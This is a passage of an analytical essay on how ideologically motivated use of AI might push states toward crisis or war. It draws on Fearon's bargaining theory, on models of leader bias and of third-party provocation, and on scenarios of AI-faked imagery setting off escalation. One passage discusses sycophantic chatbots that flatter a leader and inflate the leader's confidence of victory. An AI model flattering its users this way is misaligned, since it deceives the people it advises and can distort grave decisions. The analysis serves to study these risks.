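# Ideologically motivated use of AI and the risk of crisis and war between states

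## The actors, the terms and the routes to a crisis

Governments, political movements and individuals use artificial intelligence to spread an ideology, recruit for it, silence its opponents or fight for it. Some of this activity involves disputes between states that already distrust each other. Whether it could raise tensions between them or start a war depends on whether ideology makes war more likely at all, whether AI adds to that danger, and whether states contain the incidents that result.

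Very little research directly addresses how ideologically motivated use of AI might lead to crisis or war between states, so most of the evidence comes from related subjects. In *Ideology in civil war*, Gutiérrez Sanín and Wood (2014) argued that theories that leave out ideology cannot explain mass killing, among other things, but their subject is how armed groups behave inside a country. Research on AI and war has focused on nuclear weapons, and even there, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, the evidence needed for an empirical verdict does not yet exist. Evidence from related subjects can also mislead, since how guerrillas treat villagers, for example, may have little bearing on how two nuclear-armed governments treat each other.

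Much of the theory also predates the AI systems of late 2026. The leading systems work as agents that take a goal and use software tools to carry out a long task with little supervision, alone or in large teams. They can argue a political case with each reader individually at very low cost. They generate images, voices and video that can pass for real, and they can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Developers' safeguards do not prevent all misuse.

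### What makes an aim ideological

An ideology is a shared set of beliefs about the right way to order society that guides political action. These beliefs can be religious or nationalist. In *Ideology and armed conflict*, the political scientist Jonathan Leader Maynard defends a similarly broad definition against the complaint that it makes ideology important by definition. He argues that everyone has a personality, yet theories about personality have had limited success in political science, and ideology could likewise be universal but explain little.

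An ideological actor is a government, movement or individual whose goals in a dispute come largely from an ideology, not from gain or security alone. Fanaticism is narrower and more extreme, so the argument that fanatics cannot bargain applies only to some of these actors. Leader Maynard regards the usual contrast between ideological and strategic motives as false, because an ideology shapes what people take their interests to be. Lenin, Mao Zedong and Osama bin Laden, for example, all thought hard about strategy as part of their political worldviews. If so, it is difficult to judge whether an actor's goals come largely from ideology.

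Motives also differ among people on the same side. Leader Maynard distinguishes four ways an ideology can drive behaviour. Some people are committed to the beliefs for their own sake. Others adopt them sincerely but at second hand, often because their friends or organisation hold them. Others conform to what those around them seem to expect. And some use the ideology to win support or advance a career.

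Ideology contributed to the American case for invading Iraq in 2003 in four ways. Key officials in the Bush administration had long believed in remaking the Middle East through democracy. After the attacks of September 2001, the idea offered a wider circle of sympathisers a plausible plan. The sidelining of critics put pressure on other officials to conform, and the argument helped to win public support. A state or movement can therefore act on an ideology even if few of its members deeply believe in it.

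Leader Maynard's cases suggest several signs that an aim is ideological rather than strategic, though no single sign is conclusive. One of the best is what people say in private. Soviet archives, once opened, showed officials reasoning in Communist terms in closed meetings, which is evidence against the view that the doctrine was only for show. Another sign is self-defeating conduct, as when Islamic State persisted with its brutality and its refusal to cooperate with other groups even where both damaged its cause.

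Timing and inconsistency can suggest that a leader or group adopted an ideology for strategic reasons. Fidel Castro tied Cuba's government to Communism only in the summer after the revolution of January 1959, largely because the Cold War made the choice advantageous. Hmong fighters in Laos, who were at war with Communists, presented themselves to the United States as anti-Communists, while Hmong across the border in Thailand, who were at war with a government that Washington backed, sided with the Communist Party. Judgements about motive can also go out of date, as Cuban leaders later came to believe sincerely in the Communism that Castro had adopted for advantage.

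Reckless or self-defeating conduct needs particular care as evidence of fanaticism, because frightening an opponent is also an ordinary tool of statecraft. In July 1961, during the standoff over West Berlin, President Kennedy read a memo by the economist Thomas Schelling on how to use nuclear weapons if the fighting went badly. Schelling advised choosing targets for the message they would send and measuring success by how well Washington managed the level of risk. Fanaticism does not explain this advice, whatever its merits. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, finds the memo unsettling and quotes the later objection of the defence official Paul Nitze that three weapons would bring six in reply, then twelve, until somebody decided to strike first in earnest.

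### Three kinds of actor

Ideological governments command armies and in some cases nuclear weapons, so they can decide to start a war. Leader Maynard cites research suggesting that actors are more likely to see each other as threats the further apart they are ideologically. But ideologically close groups can also fight. Peru's Maoist insurgents, Sendero Luminoso, attacked rival left-wing groups as well as the state.

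Movements without a state can cause or fake an incident and leave governments to react, though they cannot send an army across a border in a country's name. Their ideology both helps and hinders them. Declaring for jihadism, for example, gives a group access to a transnational network of fighters and sympathisers, but it also alienates moderates and prompts powerful states to intervene against the group.

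Groups that a state backs or tolerates are harder to interpret, because the state and the group may want different things. During the Cold War, revolutionaries around the world appealed to Moscow in Marxist language. Soviet leaders did not always want to fund them, but felt intense pressure to do so because their own legitimacy rested on Marxist doctrine. A state may also tolerate a group for ideological reasons. Leader Maynard cites work that attributes the Indian and Pakistani governments' handling of militias partly to their elites' differing ideas of the nation.

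Attribution, meaning establishing who carried out an attack or made a piece of content, is especially fraught with such groups. A government that suffers an attack may, rightly or wrongly, blame the group's patron, which has territory to strike. *Understanding Escalation* (Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study for the US Army, lists fifteen factors for judging whether a policy option risks escalation. One is whether allies, partners or proxies are making matters worse. None concerns ideology as such, and the nearest is whether a step signals more absolute aims or less willingness to compromise.

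### Crisis stability and four kinds of escalation

Crisis stability is the degree to which states in a tense confrontation lack reasons to strike first or escalate. Schelling set out the theory at length in 1960, and Acton (2013) reconstructs it in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*. If each of two states could destroy much of the other's nuclear force by striking first, each has cause to fear a first strike and knows that the other fears one too. That fear alone can persuade a government that waiting is more dangerous than attacking. In October 1969, during a border crisis between the two Communist powers, the Chinese defence minister Lin Biao put China's nuclear forces on alert because he thought a Soviet nuclear attack was imminent, but no attack came.

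Acton would reserve the term for nuclear first use out of fear that the other side is about to strike. *Crisis Stability in the Twenty-First Century*, from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, applies it to any incentive to pre-empt or escalate. The wider sense is more useful for analysing ideological uses of AI, since a hoax or a cyberattack could worsen a crisis long before anyone considered using nuclear weapons.

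On either definition, instability does not produce a war by itself. Acton stresses that the theory concerns states whose relations are already badly strained, for whatever reason. Ideology mostly affects that strain, while AI could affect both the strain and the fear of being struck first. Cold War analysts modelled missiles and silos because they could count them. Acton notes that they could not count emotion, pressure, bad advice, misperception or poor communication. AI-made content and AI advice would affect a crisis through these factors.

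Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. Mazarr and colleagues add that the increase must cross a threshold that at least one participant considers significant. The two sides can therefore disagree about whether the conflict has escalated.

Deliberate escalation is a choice. In the First World War Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in the hope of crippling Britain's war economy.

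Inadvertent escalation happens when a government acts deliberately but does not realise that its opponent will treat the act as crossing a line. For example, in late 1950 General Douglas MacArthur's forces drove towards the Yalu River, on North Korea's border with China, and China entered the Korean War.

Accidental escalation begins with an event nobody intended. In August 1940 German bombers hit London by mistake. British aircraft raided Berlin the following night, and the exchange contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz.

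Escalation between two states is catalytic when a third party causes it, and a catalytic war is one that starts this way. Johnson (2021), in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, argues that setting off such a war is becoming a more accessible option for a non-state group than acquiring a nuclear weapon. No catalytic nuclear war has occurred, as Johnson acknowledges in a shorter version, the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*. Johnson gives a small real-world example, a hoax that needed no AI. In 2016 a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister responded on Twitter with a reminder that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. The Israeli defence ministry exposed the story as fiction, and the matter ended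 there.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) points out that few wars in history have started without policymakers' authorization. If that is right, accidents and hoaxes matter mainly because of how leaders choose to respond to them.

### Four routes to a crisis

An ideological leader may use AI to make decisions or to fight. A machine with authority to launch nuclear weapons looks unlikely. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that authoritarian leaders are the least willing to hand over such decisions, and notes that in China the authority belongs solely to the chairman of the Central Military Commission. But autocrats often distrust their own armed forces, and some might prefer a machine's advice to a general's. Leaders seem more likely to take advice from AI than to give it launch authority. The known hazard of taking its advice is automation bias,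 the habit of deferring to a machine on matters that a person is better placed to judge.

A third party may use AI to provoke a crisis between two states, as in Johnson's scenarios for the Modern War Institute. In one, false imagery of missile launchers on the move floods social media during a tense period. In another, a fabricated video of one state's commanders plotting an attack reaches the other state's intelligence service. That state cannot verify the video in time and strikes. Johnson presents the scenarios as fiction and gives no probabilities, and each scenario requires every safeguard to fail. Johnson acknowledges that detection tools or a quiet message between the governments might stop the escalation. Formal models of provocation address the more basic question of why a government would heed a provocateur at all.

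Propaganda made with AI may harden public opinion, so that leaders find compromise too politically damaging at home. It can do this without converting many people, because a strident minority, or one that controls propaganda, can look like a majority, and moderates then keep quiet or comply. Leader Maynard gives the example of Yugoslavia in the early 1990s. The evidence of mass nationalist extremism there is fairly weak, but nationalist appeals still succeeded, perhaps because many Serbs perceived a dominant nationalist mood and went along with it. A small group could try to create the same perception by using AI to imitate a crowd, but only empirical evidence can show whether any group has managed this.

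The last route is rivalry over AI itself. In *AI and International Security*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Puscas warns that states are developing and brandishing AI amid intense competition and as an urgent matter of national security. So far this is a contest over power, but it would become ideological if each side came to see the other's systems as carriers of a hostile way of life. The Cold War is a precedent for how such a contest spreads. Groups with no deep attachment to capitalism or communism framed their local wars in those terms to win a superpower's support.

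These routes can overlap, and they do not match the categories in most published risk models. Puscas, for instance, sorts the dangers to global security by outcome (miscalculation, escalation and proliferation) rather than by the user's motive.

### The case that AI could calm crises

AI might also make crises safer, and the best-developed argument for this concerns early warning. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a malfunction. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how algorithms might help an officer in Petrov's position. If software can detect a launch or identify a false alarm sooner, leaders gain minutes to think. Machines might also avoid mistakes that people make when tired or angry. Armed forces also have strong reasons to keep control of their most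 destructive weapons. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear arms.

The same essay gives reasons for doubt. Developers would have to train a warning system on simulated nuclear attacks because no archive of real ones exists. Users also tend to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, and only later about as much as they should, so the early years are the most dangerous.

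Part of the reassurance also depends on slow progress in AI. According to the essay, AI is unlikely to soon let one state track and destroy another's mobile missiles or submarines, but the danger grows if capabilities advance faster than experts forecast. In a 2017 survey it cites, AI researchers on average expected a machine that could do mathematical research in about 45 years, but AI systems were proving new theorems within ten. Missile tracking also depends on sensors, batteries and communications, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason to treat this part of the argument as tentative.

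The case for using AI in verification is weaker. Puscas lists verification among the confidence-building measures that states have used to reduce mistrust, and Johnson suggests that social media could provide an independent check on governments' claims about a threat. AI could sift social media quickly, but the same channels also carry fabrications.

Warning and verification work best between governments that want to avoid a war. They can correct a false alarm or expose a hoax, and so can help prevent inadvertent, accidental and catalytic escalation. They help much less against a leader who understands the situation and wants the confrontation anyway.

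## Bargaining theory: why ideological aims can make a settlement impossible

It is hard to explain why a leader who understands the danger would still want a confrontation, because war is a destructive way of getting anything. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave this puzzle its standard form. Whatever a war eventually decides, the two governments could have agreed to the same outcome beforehand and avoided the loss of lives and money, and both know this before it starts. A good explanation of war must therefore show what prevented a settlement, and Fearon found that several familiar explanations do not. Two of these are that no world government exists to stop states from fighting, and that each side may expect to gain more than it loses. These facts can make fighting look attractive, but they don't explain why a deal would look worse.

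### The bargaining range

In Fearon's model, states A and B must divide a prize worth 1, such as a disputed territory. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the winner takes everything. War has a cost of cA for A and cB for B. Fighting is worth p − cA to A on average, so A prefers any settlement that gives it more than that. By the same reasoning, B prefers peace as long as A's share stays below p + cB. The shares between these two limits form the bargaining range, the set of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting.

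Suppose each side has an even chance of winning and war would cost each of them 0.1. Fighting is then worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each side. Each will accept any settlement that gives it at least 0.4, so A's share can lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The range is 0.2 wide, which equals the combined cost of the war, whatever the odds. If A's chance of winning rose to 0.8 and both sides knew it, the range would move to between 0.7 and 0.9. A stronger state gets a better deal, but its strength does not by itself cause a war.

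Now suppose A's leaders come to believe they have a 0.75 chance of winning, perhaps because they think God or history is on their side, while B still puts A's chance at 0.5. A will accept nothing below 0.65 and B will concede nothing above 0.6, so no settlement is acceptable to both. In general, this happens when A's estimate of its own chance exceeds B's estimate of it by more than the combined cost of war.

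Ideology can also close the bargaining range when leaders judge the odds correctly. Suppose A's leaders know that their chance of winning is 0.5 but value fighting itself at 0.25, as a religious duty or a proof of national vigour. War is worth 0.5 − 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.65 to them, so they make the same impossible demand. Fearon mentions this case but sets it aside by assuming that states do not enjoy fighting for its own sake. That assumption is reasonable for most governments, but it excludes those whose ideology glorifies war.

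An outside observer might find it hard to tell these two versions of A apart, but they need different remedies. Good evidence about the military balance could bring the overconfident leaders back to negotiations, and it would only have to lower their estimate to just under 0.7. Such evidence would not help with the leaders who value fighting, because they have made no error for it to correct.

Caring intensely about a cause has a weaker effect. Fearon measures the costs of war relative to the value of the prize, so an ideology that made the same territory worth five times as much to both sides would cut each side's cost from 0.1 to 0.02. The range would shrink to between 0.48 and 0.52, making an agreement harder to find but still possible.

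### Secrets and promises

Fearon asked how war could happen between rational leaders who dislike fighting. One of his two main answers is private information combined with a motive to lie about it. Each government knows things about its own forces and resolve that the other does not. If they pooled what they knew, they would agree on the odds and find a settlement. But each has reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, or to hide it if surprise would help in a war.

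Russia and Japan failed to settle in this way before their war of 1904. Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly win. Japan's chief of staff estimated that his country had about an even chance if it attacked at once. The two estimates add up to well over 1, as they do in the example with the overconfident A. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how far their army had improved, but they could not use this knowledge to persuade the Russians, who would not have believed a mere claim of strength, and explaining the war plan would have ruined it.

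For the same reason, words alone do little to convince rivals. In July 1914 German leaders discounted Russian warnings, and the foreign secretary remarked that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". To be believed, a government must do something that a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising troops, and such steps bring a real risk of war.

Fearon's other main answer is the commitment problem, in which a settlement fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it. A large first-strike advantage can create this problem. If A would win with probability 0.65 by attacking first but only 0.4 by waiting to be attacked, the gap of 0.25 exceeds the combined cost of war in the worked example, so every division of the prize leaves at least one side tempted to attack. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has often caused a war by itself. More plausibly, it narrows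 the range of acceptable settlements and makes other problems harder to solve.

A shift in power over time seems to matter more. A rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can hold it to the promise, so the declining state may prefer to fight while it still can. In Fearon's formula, even a small shift can be enough. Suppose the prize yields 1 each year, both sides value next year's yield at nine-tenths of this year's, and war would cost the declining state a tenth of the prize's total value. The rising state has an even chance of winning today. If that chance will rise next year to more than about 0.57 and stay there, the declining state does better to attack now, even if the rising state offers it all of this year's yield.

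Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect an attack. Ideology could make that fear much worse, though Fearon does not draw this inference. A government that expects a stronger rival to abolish its religion or political system has more to lose than one that expects the rival to demand better trade terms.

### Prizes that nobody will divide

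States could also go to war because the issue in dispute cannot be divided. Fearon accepts this logic but doubts it explains much. States can pay each other, link one dispute to another, or take turns. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to divide construction contracts among families and avoid a war. When leaders reject such arrangements, Fearon looks for the reason in domestic politics rather than in the issue itself. European princes once bought and sold provinces freely, but nationalism made this much harder for their successors.

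Some people, however, hold values that they refuse to trade against anything else, which psychologists call sacred values. Althaus and colleagues argue in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* that such values are more common and more intense among fanatics. They cite research in which offers to compromise on a sacred value backfired because the recipients saw any concession as a moral betrayal.

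The effect on bargaining depends on how strict the value is. Suppose A considers anything less than the whole prize worthless, as a movement might consider partial control of a holy city. Compromise is then worth 0 to A, while war is still worth 0.4. B can keep the peace only by giving up everything, and since war is worth 0.4 to B as well, it will fight. A still weighs the cost of war, however, and would back down if its chance of victory fell below 0.1. A stricter believer would not weigh lives or money against the prize, so threats of punishment would have no effect. A patient believer of this kind might still wait for better odds before going to war.

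Fearon's proof does not cover either kind of believer, because it assumes that leaders like being sure of half the prize at least as much as an even chance of getting all or nothing. Fearon doubted that many leaders had preferred the gamble, but allowed that Hitler might have.

The examples that Althaus and colleagues give do not all support the strict version. They describe surrender as a sacred prohibition for imperial Japan, whose government fought on after losing its navy and air force and after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima. Yet it surrendered after the second bomb, so enough destruction could overcome the prohibition. Althaus and colleagues also point to the Jerusalem site of the Al-Aqsa Mosque and the Temple Mount, and note that religious fundamentalists on both sides have murdered their own leaders who were willing to compromise over the Holy Land. These murders fit Fearon's view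 that the obstacle often lies in domestic politics. A leader may be willing to divide what is in dispute but refuse because a few believers would kill anyone who did.

### Leaders with more to gain than to lose

The argument so far has treated each state as a single decision-maker. In *Political Bias and War*, Jackson and Morelli (2007) instead separate the leader's interests from the country's. They define a leader's political bias as the leader's share of the gains from war divided by the leader's share of what the country puts at risk. A leader with a bias of 1 weighs war as the country as a whole would. A leader who would keep most of the plunder, or win glory while others died, has a bias above 1.

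If both leaders are unbiased (a bias of 1) and can make binding deals, one can always pay the other enough to keep the peace. Higher biases can make this impossible. In one example, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning. War costs each of them 10, and the winner takes 40 from the loser. The expected gain is 20 and the expected loss is 30, so an unbiased leader stays at peace. A leader attacks only if their bias is above 1.5. If one leader has a bias of 3 and the other is unbiased, the unbiased one pays 10 and avoids the war. If both have a bias of 3, both want to fight and no payment can prevent it.

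In the example, voters benefit from choosing a hawk when the neighbouring country has an unbiased leader, because the hawk obtains a payment of 10 without a war. Jackson and Morelli show that when such payments are possible, at least one country will choose a biased leader. If the countries are also unsure how much a future war would yield, some of these choices lead to war.

Jackson and Morelli call their model materialistic, and it does not include ideology. But their definition of bias covers anything that makes the leader's incentives differ from the country's, including a distorted view of the gains. Counting ideological reward as a source of bias is therefore a natural extension of the model, though they do not test it. A leader who expects a place in sacred history for recovering lost land would have a high bias even without keeping any of the plunder.

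Peaceful dealings with such a leader may not last. *Bargaining with a biased autocrat* extends the model to a leader who stays in power for a long time, and finds that in some cases war comes only after a substantial delay. Several years of peace are therefore weak evidence that an ideological ruler can be appeased permanently.

### The argument that fanaticism makes war likelier

Althaus and colleagues draw on Fearon and the economist Christopher Blattman to list five causes of war. They argue that fanaticism worsens four of them: overconfidence, sacred values, leaders who do not bear the consequences of war, and commitment problems. They see little effect on the fifth, private information, except that fanatics may have a taste for risk.

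Ideology can make a group overconfident about winning a war. When Islamic State set out in 2014 to create a caliphate across Iraq and Syria, its total budget may have been about $2 billion, and it faced a coalition backed by the United States, whose military budget was in the hundreds of billions. The essay attributes the decision to fight against such odds to ideological zeal. A person who is certain of divine favour, or of the direction of history, has little reason to think less of their chances when the evidence is unfavourable.

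Althaus and colleagues argue that fanatics in power almost always set up autocracies, and that autocrats can send others to die. This fits Jackson and Morelli's model well. But Althaus and colleagues add that a fanatical population may want war as much as its leaders do, and cite the tens of thousands of volunteers who travelled from more than eighty countries to join Islamic State. In that case the leader is not biased relative to the country. Both value fighting, as in the worked example where A demands 0.65, so making the leader more answerable to the public would not help.

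Althaus and colleagues suggest that other people believe fanatics' threats more than their promises. If someone thinks you are evil, their threat to kill you is convincing, but their offer of friendship is much less so. Althaus and colleagues present this as plausible, not established. If they are right, distrust of the fanatic's promises is the main obstacle to a settlement, because an opponent who expects the fanatic to break any agreement has no reason to make one. Believable threats can even prevent a war, because an opponent who knows how far the fanatic will go can concede in time.

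The two historical examples are both open to another reading. In one, Finland refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union in 1939, partly because it could not trust Stalin to stop there, and the Winter War followed. Fearon uses the same war to illustrate a commitment problem over strategic territory. Under any Russian government, gaining the islands would have strengthened the Soviet position and made further demands easier to enforce. Finland could also judge Stalin by what he had just done in the Baltic states, without considering his ideology.

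The other example is Nazi Germany's attack on the Soviet Union in 1941, which broke their non-aggression pact. It supports the claim that fanatics break promises, but it also shows that two governments with violently opposed ideologies could reach a bargain and cooperate for almost two years.

This is the core of the pragmatic reply, and much of the evidence for it comes from the essay itself. The essay acknowledges that Hitler, Stalin and Mao were often skilled strategists, and uses the term "pragmatic compartmentalization" for the habit of keeping doctrine out of areas that matter for power. It also notes that Iran, North Korea, China and Russia cooperate despite very different official beliefs. An actor who can set doctrine aside to build rockets or choose allies may be able to do so in a crisis too.

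Rivalry over security could also explain many of the same wars. Althaus and colleagues themselves class the First World War as mainly geopolitical. According to Fearon, German leaders accepted the risk of a general war in 1914 partly because they feared the growth of Russian power. But even in this case, ideology and security are hard to separate. Austrian and German leaders feared a stronger Russia partly because its support for the Slavs could have broken up Austria-Hungary from within, a danger that existed only because of nationalism. The reply therefore rebuts the claim that fanatics cannot bargain, but it does not show that ideology leaves the bargaining range unchanged.

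The available evidence is not enough to determine how large the effect is. Althaus and colleagues compile death tolls, which measure the scale of killing but not how often negotiations with fanatics fail compared with negotiations between other rivals. They also judge that fanatical ideologies clearly govern only three authoritarian states today, Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan, which together have about 2% of the world's population. Milder forms of overconfidence and bias are far more common, and either can leave no settlement that both sides prefer to war.

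### What AI could change

Neither Fearon's model nor Jackson and Morelli's includes AI, so applying them to AI requires inference. The quantities to watch in these models are each side's expected chance of victory, the cost of fighting and the speed at which power shifts. Leaders' beliefs about all three depend on the advice they receive.

RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation completed in 2023, models a confrontation between major powers over a third country. It identifies three ways AI-controlled military robots may make war more likely: they can improve the prospects of success, reduce the economic costs of war and increase the political benefits of fighting. None of these effects is certain, but each would give US rivals a slightly stronger incentive to use force. The dissertation recommends that the United States improve its own prospects of success and lower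 the cost of mobilisation so that its commitments deter an attack.

In Fearon's model, if both sides know that one state's chances of winning a war have improved, the bargaining range merely shifts. The improvement becomes dangerous when one side does not know about it or does not believe it is real. AI seems likely to create such disagreements about military strength. A rival can count tanks by satellite but cannot easily see a software upgrade, and a state that demonstrates the upgrade may help its rival to counter it. Japan faced much the same difficulty before its war with Russia in 1904.

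The argument about casualties has attracted more attention. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue that replacing soldiers with machines reduces an attacker's casualties, and so the political damage of starting a war. They expect more low-intensity conflicts between evenly matched rivals, which could then escalate. In *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, Sterbenz and Trager make a similar case with American figures. The United States lost 10% of its aerial personnel in Vietnam but no pilots in 568 drone strikes between 2002 and 2015. This comparison overstates the advantage of drones, since North Vietnam had strong air defences and most of the drones' targets had none.

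Lowering the cost of fighting would make the bargaining range easier to close, though it would not close it alone. Suppose machines cut that cost in the worked example from 0.1 to 0.02 for each side. The range shrinks from 0.4–0.6 to 0.48–0.52. Talks then fail if A believes it will win with probability 0.55, rather than 0.75, or if it values fighting at 0.05, rather than 0.25. In Jackson and Morelli's example, the same proportional cut, from 10 to 2, lowers the bias at which a leader attacks from 1.5 to 1.1. If these models are roughly right, AI's main effect would be to make mild ideological commitment as dangerous as strong commitment used to be.

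This reasoning applies best to limited clashes. Drones do little to reduce losses in a war that destroys cities, and nothing to reduce them in a nuclear war. There is also some evidence against the political part of the argument. The RAND dissertation found that robotic technology had no significant effect on Russian public support for a military intervention in a hypothetical scenario, while moral arguments had the most influence. This is only one scenario in one country, but it suggests that persuading the public that a war is righteous may matter more than keeping soldiers out of danger.

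AI could also speed up shifts in power. Fearon's formula depends on how much the balance changes before the rising state can make up for it with concessions. A sudden change leaves no time for the many small bargains that a slow one allows. If a lead in AI quickly became a military lead, a rival might see a brief last chance to act, especially if it expected the winner to impose a hostile ideology. States have sometimes eased such fears by limiting or sharing new sources of strength. In classical European diplomacy, for example, a power that gained territory often let others make compensating gains. It is less clear how a state could share a software advantage in a way its rival would trust.

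Advice to leaders may be the most direct link between AI and ideology. Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2022) that AI can mislead autocrats. Their central claim, as quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*, is that AI can weaken autocratic regimes by "reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies". In democracies, people harmed by biased systems can protest and sometimes get them corrected. In an autocracy, leaders are less likely to find out about the bias.

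Autocrats can deceive themselves without AI. Fearon noted an older argument that leaders overrate their chances partly because they surround themselves with yes-men. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a working paper from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, formally models how this happens. In the model, dictators who use repression would suffer more if they lost power, so they pick subordinates for loyalty over competence, which makes a disastrous choice more likely. The model does not include AI, so it doesn't show whether AI would leave dictators better or worse informed.

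A chatbot that flatters a leader would add to the leader's overconfidence. A Princeton study that Marcus discusses in *sycophantic AI distorts belief, manufacturing certainty where there should be doubt* found that such flattery can leave people more certain but no better informed. A leader might also find a chatbot's flattery harder to discount than a courtier's, because the chatbot has no visible career to protect and can support its answer with pages of apparent analysis. In the worked example, the chatbot would have to raise A's estimate of its own chances from 0.5 to just above 0.7 to prevent a settlement. No study has measured whether AI advice has shifted a head of government's estimate by close to that amount.

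AI could instead correct such errors. Althaus and colleagues suggest that AI tools could help people understand a complex world, which might weaken fanaticism. They add that fanatics who insist on obedient AI may lose out to rivals who use truth-seeking AI. Fearon's analysis partly supports this hope. Analysts with the same facts can disagree about a war because the problem is too complicated for them, and Fearon suspected that this might matter more than military secrets. Better analysis would reduce such disagreements. It could also help leaders recognize when an opponent's firmness in a crisis is a sign that their own chances of winning are worse than they had thought. Leaders seem reluctant to draw this conclusion themselves, and Fearon knew of no clear case in which a government had done so.

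Such a tool would still face the obstacles that defeated diplomacy in 1904 and 1914. It could not make a rival reveal its war plans, and a government would have little reason to trust an estimate from the other side's machine. The leader would also have to want an honest answer, and a dictator who chooses officials for their loyalty may choose software the same way. An accurate forecast also would not change the mind of a leader who values the fighting itself, because that leader already knows the odds are even and still demands 0.65.

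## Models of third parties who provoke conflict between two states

War can also break out between two leaders who would both rather avoid it, if each fears that the other is about to turn aggressive. A third party who wants a confrontation can exploit that fear. Baliga and Sjöström's *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012) shows how this could happen even if the provocateur only sends a public signal and everyone knows what the provocateur wants.

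One real case cited in this literature is Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in Jerusalem in September 2000, when he led the Israeli opposition. The visit helped spark the Second Intifada, a Palestinian uprising, and derail the peace process. It is puzzling that such gestures work, because a government that recognises a provocation might be expected to ignore it.

### Two leaders who fear each other

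Unlike Fearon's model, this one has no prize to divide and no negotiation. The leaders of countries A and B each choose, at the same moment, a hawkish action (such as sending troops into disputed territory) or a dovish one. Each leader's payoff depends on both choices:

| | Other leader is hawkish | Other leader is dovish |
|---|---|---|
| **This leader is hawkish** | −c | μ − c |
| **This leader is dovish** | −d | 0 |

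Here c is the leader's loss from being aggressive, in money, lives or conscience, and only that leader knows its size. μ is the gain from being aggressive towards a dovish opponent, and d is the loss from being caught unprepared by a hawkish one. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011), an earlier and simpler treatment, describes μ as the motive of greed and d as the motive of fear.

If d is larger than μ, a leader has more reason to be hawkish when the other leader is likely to be hawkish too, and economists call the actions strategic complements. If μ is larger than d, the actions are strategic substitutes, and a leader who expects aggression has more reason to back down. Baliga and Sjöström compare the first case to the period before the First World War, when each side's fear increased the other's, and the second to the period before the Second, when a lack of deterrence emboldened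 Hitler.

Suppose a leader thinks the other side will be hawkish with probability p. Being hawkish is then worth μ(1 − p) − c on average, and being dovish is worth −dp. The leader does better to be hawkish if c is no more than μ + (d − μ)p. Each leader therefore has a cutoff, and is hawkish if their cost falls at or below it. If the other leader's cutoff is x, and F(x) is the probability that a leader's cost is at or below x, the best cutoff in reply is

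Γ(x) = μ + (d − μ)F(x).

Suppose, for example, that costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that F(x) = x, and that μ = 0.2 and d = 0.6. The rule becomes Γ(x) = 0.2 + 0.4x. Leaders with costs below 0.2 are hawkish whatever they expect, and leaders with costs above 0.6 are always dovish. Wavering leaders, whose costs fall in between, do whatever they think the other side will do.

Fear of hawkish opponents makes wavering leaders hawkish in stages. At least 20% of opponents are certain to be hawkish, so a leader with a cost of up to 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.28 will be hawkish in self-defence. That means at least 28% of opponents are hawkish, which raises the cutoff to 0.312, and so on. The cutoff x converges to the solution of x = 0.2 + 0.4x, which is 1/3, so each side is hawkish with probability 1/3. Both sides are hawkish in 1/9 of cases (11%) and both are dovish in 4/9 (44%).

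### Adding a provocateur

The provocateur belongs to country A, or has influence there, and wants its leader to act aggressively, but would prefer B to be dovish because they want A to come out ahead. The provocateur knows how much acting aggressively would hurt A's leader, while B does not. Before the leaders act, the provocateur either makes a provocative public gesture or stays quiet.

A provocative gesture makes B more likely to be hawkish, which the provocateur dislikes, so it is worth making only if it also changes what A does. If A's leader is already set on aggression, the gesture only puts B on guard. If A's leader is firmly dovish, the gesture exposes A to attack without changing A's behavior. Kellogg Insight's *A Strategy for Peace* (2012), which includes comments from Baliga, explains that provocateurs target leaders who are fairly dovish but will not stay dovish when threatened.

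In the example, the effect of a provocation can be found in two steps:

1. B realises that the provocateur would make the gesture only if A's leader was about to respond to it. B therefore expects A to be hawkish, and is hawkish too unless its own cost is above 0.6. The probability of that reaction is 60%.
2. A's leader expects this reaction, so A's cutoff is Γ(0.6) = 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.44.

Let y be A's cutoff and x be B's when the provocateur stays quiet. A replies to B in the usual way, so y = 0.2 + 0.4x. B can infer that A is either hawkish, with a cost below y, or dovish, with a cost above 0.44. The probability that A is hawkish is therefore y/(0.56 + y), and B's cutoff is x = 0.2 + 0.4y/(0.56 + y). Substituting the first equation into the second gives 0.4x² + 0.52x − 0.232 = 0, so x is about 0.351 and y about 0.341.

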